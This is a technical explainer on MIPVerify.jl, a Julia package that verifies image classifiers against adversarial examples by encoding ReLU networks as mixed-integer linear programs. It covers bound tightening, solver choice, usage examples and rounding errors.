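# MIPVerify.jl: a Julia tool for exact verification of neural networks

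## Exact verification and how MIPVerify encodes it

MIPVerify.jl is an open-source Julia package for checking neural networks against adversarial examples. A network that classifies images computes one score per label and predicts the label with the highest score. An adversarial example is an input changed in an allowed way, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network gives a wrong label or a particular label chosen by an attacker. MIPVerify turns the search for such an example into a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. A general-purpose solver, such as the commercial Gurobi or the open-source HiGHS, then solves this program.

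Vincent Tjeng wrote the package at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He and Russ Tedrake posted a first preprint on the method in November 2017, and Kai Xiao joined them for later versions. The preprint, *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017), is still the main account of how the tool works. Tjeng's 2018 master's thesis, supervised by Tedrake, has the same title, as does the paper that the machine-learning conference ICLR published in 2019. By then the largest network in the experiments had grown from a few thousand units to more than 100,000.

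The changed inputs that a verifier must consider form the perturbation family. A common choice is every image within a given l∞ distance, usually written ε, of the original, meaning that no pixel changes by more than ε. Users of MIPVerify can try to prove that a bounded family contains no adversarial example, or look for the adversarial example closest to a chosen input. The distance to that example is the input's minimum adversarial distortion.

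An older MIPVerify tutorial shows both uses on a handwritten 7 from MNIST, a standard set of small grayscale digit images. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, the closest image that the example network labels a 9 is at l∞ distance 0.046085. Gurobi took about 44 seconds to find this image and prove that the network labels no closer image a 9. When the family is limited to distance 0.03, the program has no solution, and the whole run took 0.6 seconds.

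### Complete verifiers, incomplete verifiers and attacks

A complete verifier works with the exact set of score vectors that a network can produce on inputs from the perturbation family, so given enough time it settles every query with a proof or a counterexample. An incomplete verifier works with a larger, simpler set that contains the true one. If no score vector in the larger set gives a wrong answer, the network is robust on that input. Otherwise, the wrong answer may be one the network can produce or may come only from the approximation, so the query remains unresolved.

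In practice everyone sets a time limit, so a complete verifier, like an incomplete one, leaves some inputs undecided. Tjeng and colleagues point out that the complete verifier can settle more of them if given more time. Completeness is separate from soundness, which means never reporting a false property as proved. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) lists MIPVerify among the tools claimed to be both sound and complete, though rounding errors complicate that claim.

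Attacks search for an adversarial example instead of trying to prove that none exists. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts at a random point in the family, repeatedly moves the input in a direction that increases the network's error, and pulls it back whenever it leaves the family. If PGD finds an adversarial example, the network is not robust over that family. If it fails, one may still exist, since another starting point might have succeeded. *E-Globe* (2026) classifies gradient attacks as incomplete verification because they too leave cases undecided, but they differ from incomplete proof methods, whose failure does not show that an adversarial example exists.

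A complete verifier finds the true minimum distortion, so it can also show where PGD fails. Tjeng and colleagues ran PGD with a single random start on four MNIST networks and sorted the vulnerable images by minimum distortion. PGD nearly always succeeded when the minimum distortion was small, but its success rate dropped sharply as the minimum distortion approached the attack's ε. A network whose adversarial examples mostly sit just inside that limit would therefore look robust under PGD even though it isn't.

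### The encoding

MIPVerify handles piecewise-linear networks, whose input space divides into regions on which the network is a linear function (plus a constant). Fully connected layers, convolutions and average pooling are linear and go into the program as equations. The main difficulty is the ReLU, max(x, 0), whose slope changes at zero.

Suppose a ReLU has input x and output y, and x is known to lie between a lower bound l and an upper bound u. If u ≤ 0, the output is always zero. If l ≥ 0, the output always equals the input. Either way the ReLU is stable and a single linear equation describes it. An unstable ReLU, with l < 0 < u, needs a binary variable a, equal to 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

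- y ≥ x
- y ≥ 0
- y ≤ u·a
- y ≤ x − l(1 − a)

Setting a = 0 turns the third inequality into y ≤ 0, which together with y ≥ 0 forces y = 0. Then y ≥ x requires x ≤ 0, and the fourth inequality reduces to x ≥ l, which holds anyway. Setting a = 1 turns the fourth into y ≤ x, so y = x, and y ≥ 0 requires x ≥ 0. The third becomes y ≤ u, again nothing new. So the two values of a reproduce the two branches of the ReLU and allow nothing else. (At x = 0 either value works and the output is the same.)

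The package encodes max-pooling, which passes on the largest of several values, in a similar way. For y = max(x₁, …, xₘ), it first discards any candidate whose upper bound does not exceed the largest lower bound among the candidates, since that candidate cannot raise the maximum. Each remaining candidate gets a binary variable aᵢ, and exactly one of these equals 1. The constraints are y ≥ xᵢ and y ≤ xᵢ + (1 − aᵢ)(U − lᵢ), where U is the largest upper bound among the other candidates. For the selected candidate, the last term is zero, so y = xᵢ. For the rest, the term is large enough that the second constraint has no effect. The package applies the same method to the scores of the rival labels at the network's output, and before the main solve it removes any label that provably cannot have the highest score.

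MIPVerify encodes the l∞ distance without binary variables. It adds one variable that must be at least as large as the absolute change in every pixel, and the solver minimizes that variable.

Binary variables make the program hard to solve. A solver usually begins by relaxing them, letting a take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves a linear program that it can solve quickly. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (Liao, Genest and colleagues, 2025) proves directly that the relaxed constraints for a ReLU allow every point in a triangle, with the two branches of the ReLU as its lower edges and the line y = u(x − l)/(u − l) as its upper edge. The triangle shrinks as the interval from l to u narrows.

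If the relaxed program does not decide the query, the solver picks a binary variable, fixes it to 0 in one subproblem and to 1 in another, and repeats. This method is called branch and bound. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) showed that several verifiers not based on MILP are also versions of branch and bound. In the worst case, the number of subproblems doubles with each unstable ReLU.

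The encoding is still in use, although solvers and hardware have changed since 2017. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) calls the mixed-integer formulation the root of many verification algorithms. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that the developers of α,β-CROWN, the winning verifier, still use a mixed-integer formulation for smaller networks, even though α,β-CROWN runs its own branch and bound on graphics processors.

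### A worked example

A network with one input and three hidden units is small enough to verify by hand. Let x now stand for the network's input. Its original value is 0.5 and it may move by 0.2 either way, so the perturbation family is the interval from 0.3 to 0.7. The hidden units are:

- h1 = ReLU(2x − 0.9)
- h2 = ReLU(x + 0.1)
- h3 = ReLU(x − 0.8)

The correct label has score h2, and the only other label has score h1 + h3. At x = 0.5 the scores are 0.6 and 0.1. The network is robust if the difference h2 − h1 − h3 is positive over the whole interval.

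The input of h2 runs from 0.4 to 0.8, so h2 is always active and equals x + 0.1. The input of h3 runs from −0.5 to −0.1, so h3 is always zero. Only h1 is unstable, with l = −0.3 and u = 0.5, so the program needs one binary variable.

Interval arithmetic, the method that needs the least computation, combines the worst value of each term separately. Subtracting the highest value of h1 (0.5) from the lowest value of h2 (0.4) gives a lower bound of −0.1 on the gap, which leaves open whether the gap can be negative. The bound is loose because h2 reaches its minimum at x = 0.3 and h1 reaches its maximum at x = 0.7, so no single input produces both values.

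The linear relaxation keeps the dependence on x. The upper edge of the triangle gives h1 ≤ 0.5(2x − 0.6)/0.8 = 1.25x − 0.375, so the gap is at least 0.475 − 0.25x. Over the interval, this bound is smallest at x = 0.7, where it equals 0.3. The solver has therefore proved, without branching, that the network is robust on this input.

The exact program gives the same minimum gap, 0.3. With a = 0, x is at most 0.45 and the gap is x + 0.1, which is at least 0.4. With a = 1, x is at least 0.45 and the gap is 1 − x, which is at least 0.3. The relaxation gives the exact minimum here because the worst input is at a corner of the triangle, where the triangle meets the true function.

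Finding the closest adversarial example takes more work. When x can take any value in [0, 1], the input of h1 ranges from −0.9 to 1.1 and that of h3 from −0.8 to 0.2, so both are unstable. Their triangle relaxations allow h1 to be as large as 1.1x and h3 as large as 0.2x. At the original x = 0.5, the rival's relaxed score can therefore reach 0.65, above the correct label's 0.6. The relaxed program then treats the unchanged input as adversarial and returns a distance of zero, a valid but useless lower bound.

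Branching repairs this:

| h1 | h3 | Condition for the rival to draw level | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| off (x ≤ 0.45) | off (x ≤ 0.8) | 0 ≥ x + 0.1 | impossible |
| off (x ≤ 0.45) | on (x ≥ 0.8) | none, as the ranges do not overlap | impossible |
| on (x ≥ 0.45) | off (x ≤ 0.8) | 2x − 0.9 ≥ x + 0.1, so x ≥ 1 | impossible |
| on (x ≥ 0.45) | on (x ≥ 0.8) | 3x − 1.7 ≥ x + 0.1, so x ≥ 0.9 | closest at x = 0.9 |

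The minimum adversarial distortion is 0.4. At x = 0.9, both labels score exactly 1.0, so the adversarial example is a tie. MIPVerify also allows ties by default, since the target label only has to score at least as high as the others. A user who wants it to score strictly higher must set a positive margin.

### Progressive bound tightening

Everything above depends on the bounds l and u. Good bounds shrink the triangles and, better still, show that some ReLUs are stable, which removes their binary variables. Loose bounds in an early layer also loosen the bounds in every later one. But good bounds take time to compute. Finding both bounds with linear programs requires two programs per neuron, and *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) notes that this scales badly for deep and large networks.

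Tjeng and colleagues compute tighter bounds only where these could simplify the mixed-integer program. MIPVerify goes through the network from the first layer to the last, and for each ReLU it starts with interval arithmetic. If that shows the input is never negative or never positive, the ReLU is stable and needs no tighter bounds. If the sign is still undetermined, the package solves a linear program that includes all the earlier layers with their binary variables relaxed, then keeps whichever bounds are tighter. In the first hidden layer it uses only interval arithmetic, which is provably optimal there because the input pixels vary independently.

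Suppose the small network above had a second layer containing ReLU(h2 − h1 − h3), with x again between 0.3 and 0.7. Interval arithmetic puts that unit's input between −0.1 and 0.8, so the unit is unstable. The linear program raises the lower bound to 0.3, so the unit is always active and needs no binary variable. If interval arithmetic had already given a positive lower bound, there would have been no need to solve a linear program.

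Users can also tighten bounds with the full integer program, but it is doubtful that this saves time overall on larger networks. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025) uses only linear programs because the effort of integer tightening soon outweighs what it saves later. Tjeng and colleagues note that a solver can stop the integer computation early and still return a valid but looser bound. Newer tools use faster methods. In *Clip-and-Verify*, Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) refine bounds with a specialized GPU procedure that took 0.0028 seconds per round, compared with 2.47 seconds for Gurobi stopped after ten iterations, with comparable accuracy.

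To measure how much each component matters, Tjeng and colleagues removed the components one at a time and verified a convolutional MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs at ε = 0.1. Verification took a mean of 3.52 seconds per input with all components and 7.77 seconds without progressive tightening.

Ignoring the restricted input domain caused a larger slowdown. With bounds computed over all valid images instead of only those near the image in question, the mean time rose to 57.96 seconds, excluding a one-off 3,593 seconds spent computing the bounds. The same effect appears in the worked example, where one ReLU is unstable for x between 0.3 and 0.7, but two are unstable for x between 0 and 1.

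Symmetric bounds slowed verification by far the most. They replace l and u with a single magnitude M, so each ReLU's input is assumed to lie between −M and M. This interval always contains zero, so it can't be used to show that a ReLU is stable. In the worked example, all three units would need binary variables, instead of just one unit. On the MNIST network, the mean time per input rose to 4,598 seconds, about an hour and a quarter.

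### What makes a network slow to verify

The number of ReLUs is a poor guide to verification time. The figures below are means per input from Tjeng and colleagues' experiments, which ran Gurobi 7.5.2 on eight virtual processors. CIFAR-10 is a set of small color photographs in ten classes. Both datasets have ten labels, so each input has nine other labels to rule out.

| Network | ε | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs | Rival labels ruled out beforehand | Seconds |
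|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, residual | 8/255 | 107,496 | 1,906 | 6.94 | 15.2 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 2/255 | 6,244 | 371 | 7.06 | 22.4 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 0.3 | 48,064 | 576 | 5.43 | 98.8 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 0.4 | 4,804 | 173 | 2.67 | 5.1 |
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 0.1 | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312.4 |

Verification took 15 seconds per input for the network with 107,496 ReLUs and 312 seconds for the one with 500. The true gap is wider, because the solver hit its time limit on 16% of the small network's inputs. Most of the large network's ReLUs add little work for the solver, since fewer than 2% are unstable, compared with about 60% in the small network. Bound tightening also rules out about seven of the nine rival labels for the large network before the main solve, but none for the small one.

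These two quantities explain much of the difference in verification time, but not all of it. The large network still has over six times as many unstable ReLUs as the small one, so the number of binary variables alone would wrongly predict that it takes longer to verify. The smaller CIFAR-10 network also took longer than the larger one, despite having fewer unstable ReLUs and slightly more labels ruled out. The fast cases differ from the slow ones most directly in how often the solver has to branch. For the residual network, the median input needed no branching and the mean was 41 subproblems, compared with a mean of 4,641 for the 500-ReLU network.

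Verification time depends heavily on how the network was trained. The 4,804-ReLU network from the ablation was trained by minimizing a provable upper bound on the worst-case error. A network of the same architecture, trained on PGD attacks instead, took 136 seconds per input at the same ε, nearly forty times as long. Tjeng and colleagues suspect that training a network to be robust near each training image also makes its ReLUs more stable there. In support, they found that the number of unstable ReLUs in the ablation network, which was trained for ε = 0.1, rose sharply once the allowed change passed 0.102. Two other robustly trained networks showed no such jump, so the effect depends on the training method.

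Changing the weights after training can also speed up verification. In the slow 500-ReLU network, setting the smallest 80% of first-layer weights and the smallest 25% of second-layer weights to zero and rescaling the rest cut the mean time from 312 to 70 seconds. Error on ordinary test images rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%.

Solve time also depends on which perturbations are allowed. In the 2017 experiments, the median time to find the closest adversarial example for one MNIST network was 1,116 seconds when every pixel could change freely, and 4.9 seconds when the image could only be blurred. Blurring has 24 free parameters instead of 784, and it also gives much tighter bounds on each pixel.

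Network size is still a poor predictor of verification difficulty with newer verifiers. Liao and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on a different 500-ReLU MNIST network, with five layers of 100 units, and it left about half the images undecided with a limit of 2,000 seconds per image. On a CIFAR-10 residual network with 107,496 ReLUs, it left none undecided and averaged two seconds per image. That network was trained to be easy to verify, and it labels only 29% of images correctly. Liao and colleagues also tried a full MILP encoding on the small MNIST network, with a limit of 10,000 seconds per image. It verified 40% of the images, although attacks had found adversarial examples for only about 10%.

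## The package: networks, perturbations and solvers

MIPVerify uses the same definition of a network to compute its scores for an ordinary image and to express that computation as constraints for a solver. If separate code did each job, the two versions could disagree, and a proof would then apply to a different network from the one that computes the scores.

Each layer is a Julia object. Its type determines the operation, and its fields hold the parameters, such as weights. According to MIPVerify's *Layers*, a layer that receives an array of numbers returns an array of numbers. If it receives variables from JuMP, Julia's modelling language for optimization problems, it returns JuMP variables and adds the constraints that connect them to the input. For an unstable ReLU, these constraints are the four inequalities of the encoding. A network applies its layers in order, so passing it an image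 with the Julia expression `image |> net` either computes scores or builds constraints, depending on what `image` contains. An accuracy test on ordinary images therefore also checks the weights and layer order that the solver will receive.

A newer package, MathOptAI.jl, also turns networks into JuMP variables and constraints. It accepts networks already defined in machine-learning libraries such as Flux and PyTorch (JuMP, *MathOptAI.jl v1.0 is released*, 2026). MIPVerify users have to rebuild the network from the package's own layers.

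### Supported layers

| Layer | Operation |
|---|---|
| `Linear` | multiplies by a weight matrix and adds a bias |
| `Conv2d` | two-dimensional convolution, with a choice of stride and padding |
| `Pool` | applies a function such as the maximum to non-overlapping blocks |
| `ReLU` | max(x, 0) |
| `MaskedReLU` | a ReLU with a mask that controls how it acts on each unit |
| `Flatten` | reorders the dimensions of an array and turns it into a vector |
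| `Normalize` | normalization |
| `Zero` | always outputs zero |
| `SkipBlock` | transforms the outputs of several earlier layers and adds the results |

`SkipBlock` is for residual networks, in which some connections bypass intermediate layers. In a block with two layers, the second layer processes the output just before the block, and the first layer processes the output before that. MIPVerify's *Networks* describes two containers for layers, `Sequential` for ordinary networks and `SkipSequential` for networks with such blocks.

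All of these operations are piecewise linear, as the encoding requires. A sigmoid is curved, so no finite set of linear constraints and binary variables reproduces it exactly. Softmax attention, used in transformers, can't be encoded exactly either, because it involves exponentials, division and products of quantities that all depend on the input. A user could replace a sigmoid with short line segments, but the proof would then apply only to the altered network.

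Some operations missing from the table cause no difficulty. A softmax at the end of a classifier turns scores into probabilities without changing their order, so users can leave it out. Tjeng and colleagues note that batch normalization, which rescales values inside a network, is linear after training. Users can therefore merge its constants into the weights of a neighboring layer.

Users can also write their own layers. According to MIPVerify's *Overview*, a new layer only needs to be able to compute its output from either numbers or JuMP variables. For example, a short custom layer could use the existing ReLU to build a leaky ReLU that multiplies negative inputs by 0.1, since this function equals 0.1x + 0.9·ReLU(x).

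### Importing a trained network

Training happens outside the package, usually in Python, and the user then brings in the weights. MIPVerify's *Importing your own neural net* does this with a `.mat` file, a MATLAB data format, exported from TensorFlow. With the file saved locally, the code is short:

```julia
using MIPVerify, MAT

params  = matread("n1.mat")
hidden1 = get_matrix_params(params, "fc1", (784, 40))
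hidden2 = get_matrix_params(params, "fc2", (40, 20))
scores  = get_matrix_params(params, "logits", (20, 10))

net = Sequential(
    [Flatten(4), hidden1, ReLU(interval_arithmetic),
     hidden2, ReLU(), scores],
    "my-mnist-net",
)
```

The helper function looks for entries called `fc1/weight` and `fc1/bias`, and the user specifies the expected size of the weights. MIPVerify's *Helpers for importing individual layers* lists a similar function for convolutions and options for files with other naming schemes.

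MIPVerify orders array dimensions as TensorFlow does, so arrays from other libraries often need reordering. Images have the order batch, height, width, channels, and a `Linear` weight matrix has inputs first and outputs second. PyTorch stores linear weights with outputs first and puts an image's channels before its height and width. Flux uses a third order. The newest documentation lists functions that convert linear weights from PyTorch, and convolution filters and images from both PyTorch and Flux. A November 2025 copy of the *Layers* documentation for the stable release does not list these functions, so users of that release may have to reorder the arrays themselves.

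A size check can't catch a transposed square weight matrix, because its size doesn't change, or values flattened in the wrong order, because the vector still has the right length. By default, `Flatten` reverses the dimensions, which in Julia puts the values in TensorFlow's order. A convolutional network from PyTorch needs the order [3, 2, 4, 1] instead, which puts all the values of one channel before those of the next.

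The function `frac_correct` catches most such errors by measuring accuracy on labelled images. For the example network above, MIPVerify's *Quickstart* reports 96.95% accuracy on the 10,000 MNIST test images. It calls the check crucial for imported networks because transferring parameters incorrectly is a common mistake.

### Running a query

The main function is `find_adversarial_example`. It takes the network, the image, the target label or labels, the solver and a dictionary of solver options, followed by optional settings:

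```julia
using MIPVerify, Gurobi, JuMP

mnist = MIPVerify.read_datasets("MNIST")
image = MIPVerify.get_image(mnist.test.images, 1)

result = MIPVerify.find_adversarial_example(
    net, image, 10, Gurobi.Optimizer, Dict("TimeLimit" => 600),
    norm_order = Inf,
    pp = MIPVerify.LInfNormBoundedPerturbationFamily(0.05),
)

result[:SolveStatus]
JuMP.objective_value(result[:Model])
JuMP.value.(result[:PerturbedInput])
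```

The image is the handwritten 7 from the earlier example. Julia's indices start at 1, so target label 10 is the digit 9. Except for the time limit, the query is the same as the one in *Quickstart*, for which Gurobi returned the status `OPTIMAL` and the same distance as before, about 0.046. Only 26 of the network's 60 ReLUs needed binary variables.

The result is a dictionary that contains the JuMP model, the perturbation family, the target labels, the solve status, the perturbation, the perturbed image and the output scores. The last three are JuMP expressions, and `JuMP.value` extracts their numerical values.

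With a limit of 0.03, the solver returned `INFEASIBLE_OR_UNBOUNDED`. A distance cannot be negative, so the minimization cannot be unbounded, and this status means that no adversarial example exists in the family. `OPTIMAL` means optimal within the solver's tolerance. In a MIPVerify tutorial with Gurobi's tolerance set to 40%, the solver still returned `OPTIMAL`, although it had proved only that the minimum distance was at least 0.029.

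Gurobi can also stop early with a partial answer. In the same tutorial, with no limit on the perturbation, it stopped after 29 seconds once it had proved that no image within 0.02 was adversarial. In another run it stopped after 12 seconds when it found an adversarial example closer than 0.2.

Users can give several target labels at once, or name the correct label and set `invert_target_selection = true` to target all the others. A combined query can be much faster than separate ones. With changes limited to 0.15 per pixel, Gurobi took 532 seconds to find the closest image labelled 8, at distance 0.104, and 45 seconds to find the closest labelled 9, at 0.046. A single query accepting either label took 24 seconds. One likely reason is that, after finding the 9, the solver can discard parts of the search that contain only more distant images, so it doesn't have to find the closest 8.

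### Perturbation families, distances and objectives

The argument `pp` sets the perturbation family, which determines the changes the solver may make to an image. A separate setting controls how the solver measures those changes. The default family, `UnrestrictedPerturbationFamily()`, allows any valid image. `LInfNormBoundedPerturbationFamily(0.05)` limits the change in each pixel to 0.05. `BlurringPerturbationFamily((5, 5))` allows only images produced by blurring the original with a 5-by-5 filter, whose weights the solver chooses. The method can handle any family made up of a finite number of regions with flat sides, so a user could add others.

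Restricting the family of perturbations more tightly often saves time even when the answer stays the same. The tutorial's search for the closest 9 took 41 seconds in total with no restriction and 14 seconds with perturbations limited to 0.05.

The argument `norm_order` sets the distance. All three options below gave different minima for the same change from 7 to 9, with any valid image allowed:

| `norm_order` | What it measures | Minimum | Gurobi's main solve |
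|---|---|---|---|
| `1` (default) | sum of the changes in all pixels | 4.642 | 56 s |
| `2` | square root of the sum of squared changes | 0.705 | 815 s |
| `Inf` | largest change in any pixel | 0.046 | 43 s |

The minima are on different scales, so their sizes can't be compared directly. Norm 2 requires a solver that handles quadratic objectives with integer variables, and the solver returns the squared distance as the objective value, here 0.4975. Users who want l∞ distances must set the norm to `Inf` themselves. Limiting the perturbation family to an l∞ distance of 0.05 does not change the norm, so the solver would still minimize the sum of the changes.

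The default objective, `closest`, minimizes the chosen distance. The alternative, `worst`, finds the image that maximizes the highest score among the target labels minus the highest score among the other labels. In the worked example with x between 0.3 and 0.7, this means maximizing h1 + h3 − h2. The maximum is −0.3, so the target label always scores lower than the other label. `worst` is mainly useful with a restricted family of perturbations, since otherwise the solver can choose an image of something else.

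`closest` tends to produce ties because the closest adversarial example usually lies exactly where two labels score the same, as at the minimum in the worked example, x = 0.9. The `margin` option avoids ties by requiring the rival label to win by a set amount. With a margin of 0.1, the rival's score must satisfy 3x − 1.7 ≥ (x + 0.1) + 0.1, which moves the answer to x = 0.95 and increases the distance from 0.4 to 0.45.

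Ties also matter in practice. When the *Quickstart* passes its perturbed 7 back through the network, the 7 scores 4.288351484573889 and the 9 scores 4.288351484573882, so the network still labels the image a 7, by about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵. Requiring the 9 to win by a small margin would have produced an image that the network clearly labels a 9. But a margin also weakens proofs, because an infeasible program doesn't rule out adversarial examples with a smaller margin.

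### Choosing how far to tighten bounds

Progressive tightening starts with interval arithmetic, and `tightening_algorithm` sets which further methods it may use. The setting `interval_arithmetic` allows none, `lp` allows linear programs, and `mip` also allows the full integer program as a last step. According to MIPVerify's documentation, the default is `mip`, with a limit of 20 seconds per bound for Gurobi and HiGHS. The 2019 experiments by Tjeng and colleagues used only the methods allowed by `lp`, so anyone repeating them has to change the default.

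The tutorial ran all three settings on the search for the closest 9 among all valid images:

| Setting | Building the model, including bounds | Main solve | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| `interval_arithmetic` | 0.1 s | 52.1 s | 52.2 s |
| `lp` | 0.7 s | 43.0 s | 43.7 s |
| `mip` | 300.7 s | 59.2 s | 359.8 s |

Solving the integer programs took five minutes and brought no benefit. The perturbation family was so large that all 60 ReLUs remained unstable under every setting, and tighter bounds therefore removed no binary variables. Each setting was run only once, so the differences in the main solve may be largely due to chance.

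The default was also slow on the smaller family. With changes limited to 0.05, computing bounds in the *Quickstart* took about 34 seconds under `mip`, while the whole query took 14 seconds under `lp`. These timings suggest that `lp` is the better starting point, even for a network with only 60 ReLUs. Users can also choose the setting for a single layer. For example, the import code uses `ReLU(interval_arithmetic)` for the first layer.

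### Verifying a whole test set

To measure adversarial error, a user must run the same query on many images. Tjeng and colleagues needed about ten hours on eight processors to verify all 10,000 MNIST test images for each of two networks, so an interruption could waste hours of computation. The function `batch_find_untargeted_attack`, described in MIPVerify's *Batch Processing*, targets every incorrect label for each image. It saves each output dictionary in its own file and adds a row to `summary.csv`, so it can resume if interrupted.

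When a result already exists, `solve_rerun_option` controls whether to run the image again:

- `never` skips every image with a completed solve.
- `always` repeats every image.
- `resolve_ambiguous_cases` repeats an image if the solver neither found an adversarial example nor proved that none exists.
- `refine_insecure_cases` repeats an image if the solver found an adversarial example but did not prove it the closest.

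A user could run each image with a one-minute limit, then rerun the unresolved ones with a one-hour limit. `resolve_ambiguous_cases` is enough for computing adversarial error, because an image counts as an error once any adversarial example is found. Computing the average minimum distortion also requires `refine_insecure_cases`.

The folder name combines the network's name, the perturbation family and the norm, so if two networks share a name, the function may treat one network's results as the other's. By default, MIPVerify builds and solves a program even for an image that the network already misclassifies, although the unchanged image is itself an adversarial example. Setting `solve_if_predicted_in_targeted = false` skips that work.

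### Solvers

MIPVerify builds its program in JuMP, which connects to solvers through a common interface called MathOptInterface. Each solver has a Julia package that translates between this interface and the solver's own commands, such as the one for HiGHS described in JuMP's *HiGHS.jl*. To switch from Gurobi to HiGHS, a user loads the HiGHS package and replaces `Gurobi.Optimizer` with `HiGHS.Optimizer`. The network and the query stay the same, but each solver has its own names for options. For example, Gurobi's `TimeLimit` is `time_limit` in HiGHS.

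The choice of solver greatly affects the results. In 2019, Tjeng and colleagues ran three solvers, including the open-source Cbc and GLPK, on the MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs from the ablation tests, at ε = 0.1.

| Solver | Mean time per input | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 3.52 s | 4.38% |
| Cbc | 18.92 s | between 4.30% and 4.82% |
| GLPK | 35.78 s | between 3.50% and 7.30% |

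Gurobi settled every input, but Cbc left about 0.5% undecided and GLPK almost 4%, so their results are ranges. The lower end of each range counts all the undecided inputs as robust, and the upper end counts none of them as robust. Without any MILP solver, PGD attacks had already shown that the error was at least 4.11%, and an earlier incomplete verifier had shown that it was at most 5.82%. Cbc improved on both of these bounds, but GLPK improved on neither.

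MIPVerify's older documentation named Gurobi as the preferred solver, and the *Quickstart* suggests Cbc for people without it. The newest home page recommends Gurobi for users with a license and HiGHS for those without one. Gurobi offers free academic licenses, and HiGHS is free for everyone.

There seems to be no published timing of MIPVerify with HiGHS, but Hall's *What's new in HiGHS, and thanks to JuMP for its support!* reports results from a general benchmark of 240 mixed-integer problems from October 2025. The commercial solver COPT solved 218 of them, HiGHS 157, Cbc 107 and GLPK 23. HiGHS took 6.6 times as long as COPT, Cbc 12 times as long and GLPK 36 times as long. The listing leaves out Gurobi. HiGHS will probably do better than Cbc on MIPVerify's programs too, although neural networks produce an unusual kind of program.

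### Tutorials and releases

The package comes with five tutorial notebooks, which cover a first query, importing a network, the options of `find_adversarial_example`, the output dictionary and log messages. MIPVerify's *Example Neural Networks* lists three networks that users can load by name. One is the small network used in the tutorials. The other two are the 4,804-ReLU network from the ablation tests and the slow 500-ReLU network from the same paper, so users can repeat some of the 2019 experiments without training a network. The code repository has separate branches for the ablation tests, including one with symmetric bounds.

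Old copies of MIPVerify's tutorials remain online, and their code may not run on current versions. One copy of *Managing log output* calls the solver with `GurobiSolver()` and passes a `rebuild` option that is not in the current documentation. In an early version of *Quickstart*, a network consisted of convolutional layers, fully connected layers and a softmax layer, in that order. The current version lets users combine layers freely.

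The newest release found is v0.5.4, which appears in a September 2025 snapshot of the MIPVerify repository. An April 2025 snapshot stops at v0.5.3. The current documentation requires Julia 1.6 or later. Ecosyste.ms lists the package under the MIT license, which permits commercial use and modification.

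## What exactness means when computers round

MIPVerify's encoding is exact in the sense that the MILP allows precisely the outputs the network can produce. This holds for real numbers, which can have unlimited digits, but the solver and the deployed network both round. There are therefore three versions of the network to consider: the one defined over real numbers, the one the solver computes with, and the one that is deployed.

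| Version | Arithmetic | What a MIPVerify proof says about it |
|---|---|---|
| The mathematical network | real numbers, no rounding | It is robust, unless rounding in the solver or in the bounds changed the verdict |
| The MILP in the solver | double precision, with tolerances | The solver finished its search without finding an acceptable adversarial example |
| The deployed network | the precision and order of operations of one machine | Nothing directly |

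The stored weights completely define a mathematical network, but ordinary computers can only approximate its scores. Even if the solver made no errors, its proof would be a theorem about this mathematical network and not about the deployed one, which may run in lower precision on a graphics processor and give slightly different scores for the same image. Whether the difference matters depends on how far the correct label's score is ahead of the others. Rounding might erase a lead of 10⁻⁹, but the lead in the worked example is at least 0.3, which is far more than rounding could change in such a small network.

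### How rounding changes a sum

Double precision, the usual number format in scientific computing, stores 53 significant binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2⁵³, about nine quadrillion, but just above that only every second one. The number 2⁵³ + 1 lies halfway between two representable numbers, and the standard rule rounds it down to 2⁵³. The order of a sum therefore affects the result:

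- (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ gives 0.
- (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 gives 1.

With real numbers, both sums equal 1. In single precision, a common format for running networks, the same thing happens at 2²⁴, or 16,777,216.

Networks rarely contain numbers this large, but any addition can round off the last digits. Each unit in the first hidden layer of the MNIST example adds up 784 products and a bias. Hardware often splits such a sum into parts and combines them in whatever order is fastest, so two machines with the same weights and image can round differently and compute different scores.

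### Solver tolerances

Because of rounding, a solver can't require a solution to satisfy every constraint exactly, so it accepts small violations, up to limits called tolerances. According to Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling*, Gurobi by default allows constraint violations of up to 10⁻⁶ and accepts a value as an integer if it is within 10⁻⁵ of one.

The option `mip_feasibility_tolerance` sets HiGHS's whole-number tolerance, which is 10⁻⁶ by default. HiGHS's *Feasibility and optimality* explains that the mixed-integer solver applies the same tolerance to the other constraints. The separate option `primal_feasibility_tolerance` affects only programs without whole-number variables, such as the linear programs that MIPVerify can use to tighten bounds.

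JuMP's *Tolerances and numerical issues* gives a small example in which x must be at least 0 and also equal to −10⁻⁸. No such number exists, but the solver HiGHS returned x = 0 as a solution. With a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁰, it correctly reported that the problem had no solution.

Binary variables can cause larger errors because the encoding multiplies them by the bounds. For an unstable ReLU, the constraint y ≤ u·a should force the output to zero when a = 0. If the solver accepts a = 0.00001 as zero, the output can be as high as 0.00001u. In the worked example, h1 has u = 0.5, so the error is at most 0.000005. But if the bounds on h1 were −1,000,000 and 1,000,000, h1 could reach 10 when it should be zero. The rival label would then appear to score much higher than the correct one, and the solver would report an input as adversarial even though the network labels it correctly.

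Tight bounds therefore improve accuracy as well as speed. In the MIPVerify tutorial's search for the closest 9, the largest coefficient in the program was about 800 when the bounds were computed with interval arithmetic and about 700 with linear programs. Coefficients of that size are probably bounds rather than weights. With a bound of 800, an integrality error of 10⁻⁵ allows an error of 0.008 in one unit's output. Gurobi suggests indicator constraints as an alternative. These require the output to be zero when the binary variable is zero, without using a large multiplier, but they often take longer to solve.

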